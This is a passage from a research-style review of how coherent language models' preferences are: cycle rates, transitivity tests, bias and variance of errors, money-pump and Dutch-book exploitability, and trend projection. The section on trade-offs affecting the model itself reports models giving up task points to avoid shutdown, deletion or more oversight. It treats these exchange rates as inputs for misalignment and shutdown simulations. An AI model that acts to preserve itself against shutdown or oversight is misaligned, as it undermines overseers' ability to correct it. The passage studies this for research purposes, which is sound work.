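| Moral Machine | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| City populations | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Half-lives | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.5 | not reported |

The newer and larger model has the smaller excess in six of the seven available comparisons. The exception is Qwen on moral dilemmas, where the excess more than doubled. Two pairs of models can't establish a trend, but in these comparisons the stricter measure mostly moves in the same direction as the cycle rate. Further improvement would also be easier to track with the stricter measure, because an excess of 3 points has more room to fall than a cycle rate already below 1%.

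### One ranking with noise, or several rankings?

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model holds several internally consistent rankings and uses different ones for different answers. They point out that models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C 60% of the time and the ranking B, C, A the other 40%. It will pick B over C every time, but A over B and A over C only 60% of the time. Strong transitivity would require it to pick A over C every time, so it falls short by 40 points even though neither ranking contains any noise.

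A model that switches between several rankings can show a stable cycle in its preferences. If it uses the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

To test the idea, the researchers fitted a model that draws one of up to five rankings and then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula or, with some probability, by a coin toss. They summarized the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings share the weight equally and about 1.4 if the split is 90 to 10. On moral dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In tests on artificial data, the fitting method became less reliable with five rankings, so the highest values are uncertain.

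The multiple-ranking model predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. In the factual datasets, the extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city by population, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one.

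Violations of strong transitivity don't by themselves show that an AI model has several rankings. The test assumes that noise has the same distribution for every option, but the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows each outcome its own amount of noise. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 0.2 for B and C. The AI model will pick B over C about 96% of the time but A over C only about 84% of the time. That violates strong transitivity because A's utility is noisier, even though the mean utilities give a single ranking.

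Some pairs may also be easier to compare than others. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) discusses a model by He and Natenzon in which each option has one utility, but the probability of choosing one option over another depends on their utility difference divided by a distance between them. Choices that follow this kind of model always satisfy moderate transitivity but can violate strong transitivity. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

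Their own results give another reason for caution. Gemma 4 31B violated strong transitivity in all four datasets, even though it needed only one ranking for three of them. Something other than multiple rankings must explain the violations in at least those three.

The film study seems to show the opposite. Jee and Shaw found cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples, while data simulated from the fitted Bradley–Terry models had cycles in 16.1% to 19.9%. Strong transitivity showed the same pattern. But the simulated choices were noisier than the real ones, because the simulation draws every answer at random, while the AI models ran at temperature 0 and repeated their answer to a given question 96% to 100% of the time. The result rules out film preferences being mostly noise, but it doesn't show that a single ranking explains them completely. It also suggests that a simulated agent using a Bradley–Terry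 rule fitted to such data would produce too many cycles.

Song and colleagues found few violations, which is compatible with these results because they tested only weak stochastic transitivity and a version of transitivity that allows a new ranking for every choice. Neither test would have detected most of the violations that Chawla and colleagues report.

### Trade-offs that affect the model itself

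*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested choices that are closer than films and jokes to the decisions in misalignment simulations. Each model played a game in which it picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with instructions to maximize its points. In five versions, picking 3 also had a stated penalty for the model: less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. In a sixth version, there was no penalty, and picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked 50 times at each level.

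The test covered eight models, which gives 48 combinations of model and trade-off. The relation between intensity and choice was statistically significant in 23 of them. The researchers also sorted the combinations by the size and shape of the response: one was a smooth adjustment, four were a switch at a threshold, 17 were weak trade-offs and 26 showed no trade-off. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

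The number of significant relations, out of six, shows no steady trend across generations. It rose from none for GPT-3.5 Turbo to six for GPT-4o, then fell to four for GPT-5. It rose from none for Gemini 1.5 Pro to six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.1 had one each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had five.

These counts are a poor measure of coherence, however. A model whose only preference is for more points will always pick 3, whatever the penalty to itself. Its preferences would be perfectly coherent, but the study would record no trade-off. Claude Opus 4.1 may be an example, since its choices did not vary with intensity in four of the six categories but switched abruptly when the penalty was deletion. The prompt also told models to maximize their points, so models that follow instructions better could make fewer trade-offs for that reason.

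A related problem is that the classification ranks agents with low choice precision above those with high precision. Picking 3 earns one point more than picking 2, so an agent should switch to 2 once avoiding the penalty for picking 3 is worth more than one point to it. An agent with high precision will switch abruptly and one with low precision will switch gradually, but the researchers reserve their highest category for gradual changes.

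A model that accepts a severe penalty more often than a mild one would be better evidence of incoherence. The researchers classified 46% of combinations as unstable, a category that includes such reversals. But some of the instability is probably sampling noise, because with 50 answers per level the standard error of a choice probability can reach 7 percentage points, and a single small reversal keeps a pattern from being classified as steady.

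The study is more useful for setting the utilities of a simulated agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra point at a deletion intensity of about 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so at about 0.5. A simulation of shutdown or deletion needs this kind of exchange rate between the task and the model's own continuation, which a coherence score doesn't provide.

### Systematic and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* is the study that most directly challenges the idea that coherence rises with scale. Hägele and colleagues ran each model at least 30 times per question, on tasks with a clear standard of success, and divided its error as follows:

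error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes almost cancel out on average.

Error-incoherence can rise even when bias and variance both fall. In the version of the measure based on squared distances, a model that answers a two-option question wrongly with probability q has a bias² of 2q², a variance of 2q(1 − q) and a total error of 2q, so its error-incoherence is 1 − q. If the model improves from 40% wrong answers to 10%, bias² falls from 0.32 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.48 to 0.18, but error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

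The results for Qwen3 have a similar structure. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. As a result, error-incoherence decreased on easy questions and tended to increase on the hardest, although total error fell throughout. On the hardest MMLU questions, Gemma 3 followed the same pattern and Llama 3 did not.

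In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They knew the exact goal, so they could check which a network learned first, the goal or the ability to reach it. As the networks got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to carry out a long sequence of steps reliably. The networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance here measures differences between starting points rather than between repeated attempts at the same problem.

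Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning or more actions in every setting the researchers tested, which made this trend more consistent than the effect of size. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had more error-incoherence. This controls for the difficulty of a question but doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors. For some questions, short arguments may be able to support only one answer, while long arguments can support several.

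Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced it much more. With o4-mini on a graduate-level science test, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.18, averaging nine attempts reduces variance to 0.02 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent that acts in the world often can't average attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again.

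### Can cycles fall while error-incoherence rises?

The two Bradley–Terry systems from the first table show that reducing noise can make a system more coherent by one measure and less coherent by the other. Suppose that the option with the higher utility is also the correct answer in each pair. Raising choice precision from 1 to 3 reduces noise, so the cycle rate falls from 12.7% to 0.45% and the share of wrong answers falls from 22% to 3%, but error-incoherence rises from 0.76 to 0.95.

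So the results of Hägele and colleagues don't contradict a falling cycle rate. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes the related objection that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever errs, while a rock would count as coherent. RobertM also argues that Hägele and colleagues emphasize the less common results, since error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

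Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, agreed in reply that a model with tiny and mostly random errors would be in a much better position than one with systematic errors, and defended simple measurements as a better guide to future systems than thought experiments. In another reply, the team accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer tasks their most robust finding.

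The preference studies support the claim that more capable models answer isolated questions with less noise and fewer contradictions, but they don't show that a model will pursue one goal through a long task. The error study supports the claim that mistakes on long, hard tasks vary widely between attempts, and that using a larger model doesn't reliably remove this variation. It doesn't show that random error grows in absolute terms with model size, or that more capable models have less stable goals.

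Variation can sometimes be optimal. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in some games is to randomize, so a perfect player would have high variance. This matters for simulations of conflict, where a predictable agent may lose to one that randomizes.

### Matching the measure to the simulation

Choice precision is the most useful quantity to project for a simulation of single choices, such as whether an agent accepts one shutdown request, because it can keep rising after the cycle rate has almost reached zero. The researcher should estimate precision from choices like the simulated one and use strong stochastic transitivity to check whether a single utility function describes them adequately. If violations are large, the agent may need several utility functions or a different amount of noise for each option. None of these scores shows how much the agent would lose through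 an inconsistency, which requires a measure such as exploitability.

Long action sequences need a different measurement because small errors accumulate. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of departing from its plan at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a departure. At 0.1% per step, the chance is 90%. The two agents would be almost impossible to tell apart on a test of single choices. The relevant data come from repeated runs of whole tasks, with bias and variance recorded separately and in absolute terms. Error-incoherence alone isn't enough, because a value of 0.9 could describe an agent that almost never fails or one that fails constantly.

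When the question is what an agent is trying to achieve, variance is easier to measure than bias because it doesn't require a known target. Hägele and colleagues converted answers to open-ended safety questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how widely they spread. The spread grew with the length of reasoning, but it could reflect differences in wording or emphasis as well as in goals.

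Neither kind of data shows how long a model keeps a ranking, which matters if models really do hold several. An agent that draws a new ranking at every step will undo much of its own work. One that draws a ranking at the start of a task and keeps it will pursue one goal throughout, and perhaps a different goal in the next task. Both agents would give the same answers in the pairwise studies, because every question starts a new conversation. In its reply to RobertM, the *Hot Mess* team listed consistency within a single run as something it had not studied. A simulation of long tasks therefore needs a separate setting for how long a ranking lasts, and has to compare drawing a new ranking at every step with drawing one per task.

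## Can exploitability be measured and projected?

Exploitability is how much value another party can extract from an agent by using inconsistencies in its choices. In a simulation with rivals or overseers, it may matter more than the cycle rate, because it measures how much the agent loses, not just how often its answers conflict. Economists have long estimated it for people, and several groups have applied their methods to language models. The results show that models can be exploited, but they don't yet form a trend that can be projected with confidence.

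### From a cycle to a loss

Suppose an agent prefers a bicycle to a lamp, a lamp to a parrot, and a parrot to a bicycle, and would pay at least $1 for each improvement. It owns the parrot and $10. A trader offers it the lamp for the parrot and $1, then the bicycle for the lamp and $1, then the parrot for the bicycle and $1. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with its original parrot and $7. The trader can repeat this scheme, called a money pump, until the agent's money runs out. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses schemes of this kind to defend each axiom of expected utility theory.

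A cycle in survey answers doesn't show that a model would lose money this way. The survey forces a choice, but an agent can usually decline a trade, and it might do so if it prefers the lamp to the parrot by less than the trader's fee. An agent that remembers its trades could also notice at the third offer that it is about to buy back the parrot it started with.

Foresight also helps, because an agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards. If it holds the bicycle at the third offer, it will swap it for the parrot, so accepting the second offer means ending up with the parrot. It prefers the lamp to the parrot, so it refuses the second offer and has paid $1 for something it wanted. Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but argues that other versions work on agents with foresight, and that sticking to a plan made in advance is a problematic way to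 avoid exploitation. *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some of the best-known theorems about utility functions show that an agent that satisfies certain axioms can be represented as a maximizer, not that an agent that violates them will lose anything.

An agent with no cycles in its preferences can still lose money, most simply because its choices are noisy. Suppose an agent values goods in dollars and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with choice precision λ. A trader offers to swap the agent's lamp for an identical one for a fee of f dollars. The agent accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(λf)), so it accepts a $1 fee 27% of the time when λ is 1 and 0.7% of the time when λ is 5. The trader earns the most on average by charging about 1.28/λ dollars, which brings in about 0.28/λ dollars per offer, so doubling the agent's precision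 halves its loss. A trend in precision would therefore give a trend in this one kind of exploitability.

Framing can also make a consistent agent lose money. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong et al., 2026) tested language models on questions from psychology, including a pair by Kahneman and Tversky. In the first question, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people choose the sure amount in the first and the gamble in the second. A trader could charge such a person $10 to swap the gamble for the sure amount, describe the sure amount as a loss from $2,000, and charge another $10 to swap back.

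More capable models gave more human-like answers to questions like these. Claude 2 answered one of six preference questions as most people do, Claude 3 Haiku three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus four. On ten questions about beliefs, more capable models instead gave more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. These models are old and there were few questions, but the results suggest that models' beliefs can become more rational while their choices become easier to manipulate.

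The order of the options can have a similar effect. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B, Qwen 3 14B, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all their probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster note that this is harmless if the portfolios are identical, but they also describe the bias as arising among nearly identical options, so a trader might sell a slightly worse portfolio by listing it in the favoured position. Persuasion could cost the agent more, because a trader who can change its opinion between two trades can sell it something at a high price and buy it back at a low one.

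### Contradictory purchases

Economists usually estimate exploitability from purchases. An agent receives a budget and a list of prices, chooses a bundle of goods, and then chooses again at other prices. If it buys one bundle when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions among these choices. If a chain of purchases ranks bundle x at least as high as bundle y, the agent must never buy y when x would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they could all result from maximizing a single well-behaved utility function.

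Suppose there are two goods. At prices (2, 1), the agent buys the bundle (4, 2), meaning four units of the first good and two of the second. At prices (1, 2), it buys (2, 4). Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost 8 at the same prices. The first purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (4, 2) over (2, 4), and the second reveals the opposite preference, which violates GARP.

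Two indices measure the size of the violation:

- The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) shows how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. If a researcher multiplies both budgets by e, a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that cost at most 10e. The rejected bundles cost 8, so the contradiction disappears once e falls below 0.8, and the index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1.
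- The money pump index shows what a trader could earn. The trader buys (2, 4) for 8 at the first prices and sells it to the agent for 10 at the second, then buys (4, 2) for 8 at the second prices and sells it for 10 at the first. The profit is 4 on spending of 20, so the index is 4/20, or 20%.

For larger datasets, the money pump index averages the profit over every cycle that violates GARP. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) works through an example with three purchases and three such cycles. The profits are 5/20, 3/24 and 7/35 of the agent's spending, or 25%, 12.5% and 20%, which average 19.2%. A real trader would choose the 25% cycle. The average also leaves out consistent purchases, so it measures how severe the contradictions are but not how common they are.

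*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a different flaw in the CCEI: it can equal 1 even though GARP fails. With the first prices in the example changed to (1, 1), both bundles cost exactly 6. Buying (4, 2) still reveals that the agent likes it at least as much as (2, 4), and the second purchase still contradicts this. But the slightest cut to the first budget makes (2, 4) unaffordable and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1. The money pump index is 2/16, or 12.5%.

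Andrews notes that money pump indices are positive exactly when GARP fails, but can change abruptly. If (2, 4) had cost 6.01 at the first prices, there would be no violation and the index would drop from 12.5% to zero. Andrews also proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range prevents the CCEI problem with probability one, provided the agent spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and income for that choice. A researcher who wants a smooth measure to track across models could therefore use the CCEI with random prices.

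### Budget tests on language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 budgets in each of four areas: risky assets, payments now or later, payments to itself or another person, and food. They repeated each set 100 times. The average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for the 347 people in a parallel experiment. It fell significantly when the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and when they offered 11 fixed options instead of a free choice. A rival who controls how an offer is presented could exploit this kind of weakness.

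*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tests on four newer models. Two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are much larger than the others.

| Model | CCEI, risk | CCEI, social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, range across earlier experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

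Putting all 25 decisions into one prompt lowered the scores of the two small models but not those of the large ones. Offering a fixed list of options also made the small models less consistent. This fits the idea that larger models are harder to exploit, but a comparison of four models from four developers can't separate the effect of size from that of training, and the large models already score near the maximum.

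The high scores may also reflect an easy test. Andrews points out that more goods and budgets could make GARP more demanding. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analysed a harder test of this kind, with three goods and 50 budgets. Only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870. They also cite evidence that the CCEI is highly sensitive to test design.

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used a harder test with moral questions. In each of 161 rounds, a model chose from 100 combinations of answers to five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. The combinations forced trade-offs among the answers, much as prices force trade-offs among goods. Seror compared each model's consistency with that of random choices from the same lists. Only seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of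 the random datasets, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. The seven included both Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 70B, so model size was a poor predictor of the result.

Developers could also train for consistency. Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty, which requires no human labels. Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned Chronos-2, a forecasting model, on artificial shoppers whose purchases satisfied GARP. Its error in predicting real people's choices fell by 17% to 18% at most horizons and by 31% one period ahead. This shows that a model can learn the pattern of consistent choice from examples, but it doesn't show that the model's own choices became harder to exploit.

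### Betting against a model's forecasts

Few studies have directly tested money pumps on language models. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, who observed that models' intransitive preferences make money pumps possible and that their inconsistent probabilities allow Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee the trader a profit. Evidence on Dutch books is much more plentiful and goes back at least to *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024), which reports that ChatGPT was vulnerable to them because it failed to recognize that different statements meant the same thing.

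*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) reports a case in which a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in the two ranges combined. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. If the model will bet at these odds, a trader can buy a third of a unit of each separate bet from it, sell it a third of a unit of the combined bet, and make about 0.011 for certain.

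The profit grows in proportion to the stakes, so it depends on how much the trader is allowed to bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test. It checks whether a model gives the same probability to different descriptions of one event, whether it rates a broader event at least as likely as a narrower one, and whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. Andrews and Sarkar instead divide the profit by the total stake. The result also equals the smallest limit on how far each probability can change that still allows the forecasts to be made consistent.

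*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such errors occur and how large they are. It used ten logical checks and counted a violation when the guaranteed profit from betting against the model was at least as large as the profit from betting against a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, violated the negation check on 58% of questions from prediction sites and 52% of questions based on news. Across all ten checks, the rate ranged from 18% to 66%. The average profit was 0.06, measured against a simulated market maker with a $1 subsidy, so it is on a different scale from profit per unit of stake.

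Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models on forecasts for 100 combinations of stock and date, with 14 related events for each. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B allowed a mean profit of 0.2% of the stake. The profit was at least 0.1% in 48 of the 100 cases, at least 0.5% in 15 and at least 1% in 6. Randomness caused little of the profit, since 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions. The 0.28/λ formula for noisy agents would therefore miss most of it.

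Adding an irrelevant note to the request could raise the profit about tenfold. The most damaging notes were a guess of "around 70%" from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting, and a remark that the person felt optimistic. A trader who can talk to the model before betting could use such notes deliberately. But when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one query, the profit fell almost to zero. An agent that reviews all its bets together may therefore be much harder to exploit than one that prices each bet separately.

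### Is there a trend to fit?

No published series covers enough models, over a wide enough range of capability, to fit an exploitability trend. The closest is Andrews and Sarkar's comparison of 15 models, which includes Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The mean profit extracted from a model ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Less exploitable models mostly made more accurate forecasts on the same questions (rank correlation 0.91). But GPT-OSS-120B, the least exploitable, came out in August 2025 and is far less capable overall than the best models in the sample. Andrews and Sarkar also did not test whether the ranking holds with other prompts.

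*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports the only series that deliberately varies model size, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models' probabilities were nearly consistent when every question had the same format. When the format changed or the question was negated, the guaranteed profit reached 0.15 per unit of stake, with the highest value coming from the 7-billion-parameter model on facts it was uncertain about. This is evidence against assuming that exploitability falls steadily with size, but the size range is too narrow to support conclusions about frontier models.

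Dragonevskiy also gives a theoretical reason to expect some exploitability to remain. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question resembles the first group's style than when it resembles the second's, for example 0.6 and 0.4. A trader can sell the model the claim at 0.6, buy it back at 0.4 and keep the difference. More data or parameters won't remove the gap, because the model is predicting the text correctly. The argument applies only to models trained on text prediction alone, and further training can change the result.

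In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training against a simulated trader cut the trader's profit from negated questions by a factor of about 100. Half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until an added term rewarded calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Even then, part of the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter model came from near-total confidence in most answers, which can make a forecaster consistent without making it accurate.

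Training that doesn't target consistency can also affect it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced Qwen3 8B's arbitrage violations by 15% overall. The average violation fell from 0.016 to 0.004 on questions about two events both happening, but consistency on negated questions got worse. When Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o mini's forecasts after the fact, consistency improved on the checks they had targeted but not reliably on others. A projection would need to use the same checks for every model, and should not treat improvement on one check as evidence about the rest.

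Researchers could produce a usable series fairly easily. The test by Andrews and Sarkar doesn't require knowing how events turned out, so a researcher could give the same events and prompts to many models and plot the profit against a capability index. For preferences, the equivalent would be to repeatedly offer each model trades with fees, with and without a memory of earlier trades.

### What a simulation would need

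A simulation of exploitation needs three numbers: how often an exploitable inconsistency occurs, how much the agent loses each time, and how often an adversary finds one. If an adversary examines n independent opportunities and uses the first inconsistency it finds, the expected loss is

s × ℓ × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ],

where f is the share of opportunities with an exploitable inconsistency, ℓ is the loss per unit of stake and s is the stake.

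As a rough example, the guaranteed profit in the GPT-OSS-120B results was at least 0.5% of the stake in 15 of 100 cases. With a stake of $1,000, an adversary that examines one case can expect at least $0.75 from inconsistencies of this size. An adversary that examines ten has an 80% chance of finding such a case and can expect at least $4.

A low cycle rate gives little protection against an adversary that can search for cycles. If 1% of triples contain a cycle, an adversary that checks 100 independent triples has a 63% chance of finding one. At a cycle rate of 0.1%, it needs to check 1,000 triples for the same chance. The 500 outcomes in the study by Mazeika and colleagues form about 20.7 million triples, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean more than 20,000 cycles. In many of these, the preferences may be too weak for the AI to pay a fee for each trade, so a simulation also needs the loss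 per occurrence.

Researchers have measured the first two numbers for forecasts but hardly at all for preferences. The third is mostly unknown. Andrews and Sarkar calculate the best possible set of bets from all the model's answers, which assumes an adversary with full information and an agent that accepts every bet. Dragonevskiy's learned trader, which finds profitable bets by itself, is closer to a real adversary, but it was tested only on small models.

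Until better data exist, a simulation could treat exploitability as a range instead of a projected value. For bets on forecasts, results from the 15 models suggest that an agent would lose between 0.2% and 20% of the stake per set of bets to an adversary that sees every price. The researcher should run the simulation at both ends of this range, and separately vary how many opportunities the adversary can examine and whether the agent remembers its earlier trades.

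## How is a trend fitted and projected when scores are near their limit?

Of the coherence measures discussed so far, only the cycle rate has a published series that covers many recent models, so it is the best available example for a projection. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the logarithm of the cycle rate and capability. To project that trend, a researcher must choose a horizontal axis, fit a curve and put an interval around it. All three steps are harder when the best models already produce very few cycles.

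### Choosing the horizontal axis

Parameter count is the simplest axis, but many developers don't publish it, and it doesn't account for the amount of training data. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, reflects both parameter count and data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots benchmark scores against the estimated compute of each model's base version. Models built from the same base model therefore have the same position on the compute axis, and differences in their post-training appear as vertical scatter.

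Mazeika and colleagues used accuracy on MMLU. Leading models now score above 90% on that test, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. Future models can therefore gain less than ten points, and a curve fitted against MMLU would give almost the same forecast for all of them, however capable they were. Any single test with a maximum score will eventually have this problem.

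Replacing old tests with harder ones keeps a capability index below its limit for longer, but each replacement changes the scale. When Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index to version 4 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed one and changed the weights. By August the top score was 63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which also announced a smaller update that raised scores slightly. Version 5 followed on 28 October, with Claude Opus 5.5 leading at 58. In November a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

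The scores that Wang and colleagues used predate version 5 and have a standard deviation of about 15 points. A revision as large as January's would shift a model's score by one and a half standard deviations even if the model had not changed.

No simple formula converts old Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scores into new ones. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the gap between the leader and the strongest open model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. It also reports that version 5 puts 60% of its weight on private tests or hidden answers, and that Claude Opus 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings differ by 23 points. A researcher should therefore record the index version and effort setting with every score, and measure coherence at the same effort setting.

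The index can saturate too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a weighted average of nine tests, each with a maximum score. One test rates models by comparing their work with that of other models. Such ratings have no natural maximum, but Artificial Analysis rescales and caps them, and may change the reference values as models improve.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is better suited to long projections because it has no maximum. It estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and may change those values. Artificial Analysis introduced a similar scale, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from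 item response theory, a statistical method test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, switched to the Epoch index in November 2026 because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models. Globaia notes that Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can shift older scores by a few points. The safest practice is to save one copy of an index and use it for both the fit and the forecast.

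Release date requires no benchmark, and it correlated with the cycle rate about as strongly as the Intelligence Index did. Projecting by date also avoids having to forecast a future system's capability or training compute, but it assumes that developers will keep improving models at the same pace and in the same ways.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a researcher wants to predict the cycle rate of a future model that scores 80 on the version of the index that Wang and colleagues used. Their 20 models have a mean score of 34.7 and a standard deviation of 15.0, so 80 is about three standard deviations above the mean. The two highest-scoring models, at 57, are only one and a half standard deviations above it.

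If the researcher measures both variables in standard deviations, the slope of the fitted line equals the correlation. The predicted change in log cycle rate is therefore −0.67 × 3, or about −2.0 standard deviations. The 95% prediction interval around it is

±t × s × √(1 + 1/n + z²/(n − 1)).

Here n = 20 is the number of models, z = 3 is the distance from the mean, and t = 2.10 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with 18 degrees of freedom. The typical scatter of models around the line is s = √((1 − r²)(n − 1)/(n − 2)), which is about 0.76. The three terms under the square root are 1, 0.05 and 0.47, so the interval is about ±2.0 standard deviations.

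To illustrate this in percentages, suppose the mean cycle rate is 1% and the standard deviation is 0.5 on a base-10 log scale. Two standard deviations then equal a factor of ten, so the forecast is 0.1%, with a range from 0.01% to 1%. At the top of that range, the future model would be no more coherent than the average model in the sample.

About two-thirds of the variance comes from the first term, the scatter of individual models around the trend, so adding models to the sample narrows the interval only to a limited extent. With 40 models and the same correlation, the interval would be ±1.7 standard deviations, and with an unlimited number it would still be about ±1.5. Part of the scatter may be measurement error, which longer tests would reduce. The interval for the average cycle rate of many models at an index of 80 is narrower, at ±1.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.03% to 0.4%. A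 simulation of one particular system needs the wider interval for an individual model.

The formula also assumes that the 20 models are independent, although eleven come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As a rough check, the researcher can treat the sample as only ten independent observations, one for each developer. With the same correlation, the interval widens to ±2.6 standard deviations, and the forecast ranges from about 0.005% to 2%.

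The result also depends on which models are in the sample. When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models that strongly favoured the first or second option, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for Quora questions (14 models) and −0.25 for GDPval tasks (13 models). At three standard deviations above the mean, the GDPval correlation gives a forecast of −0.75 ± 3.0, which is too uncertain to establish that the cycle rate will fall.

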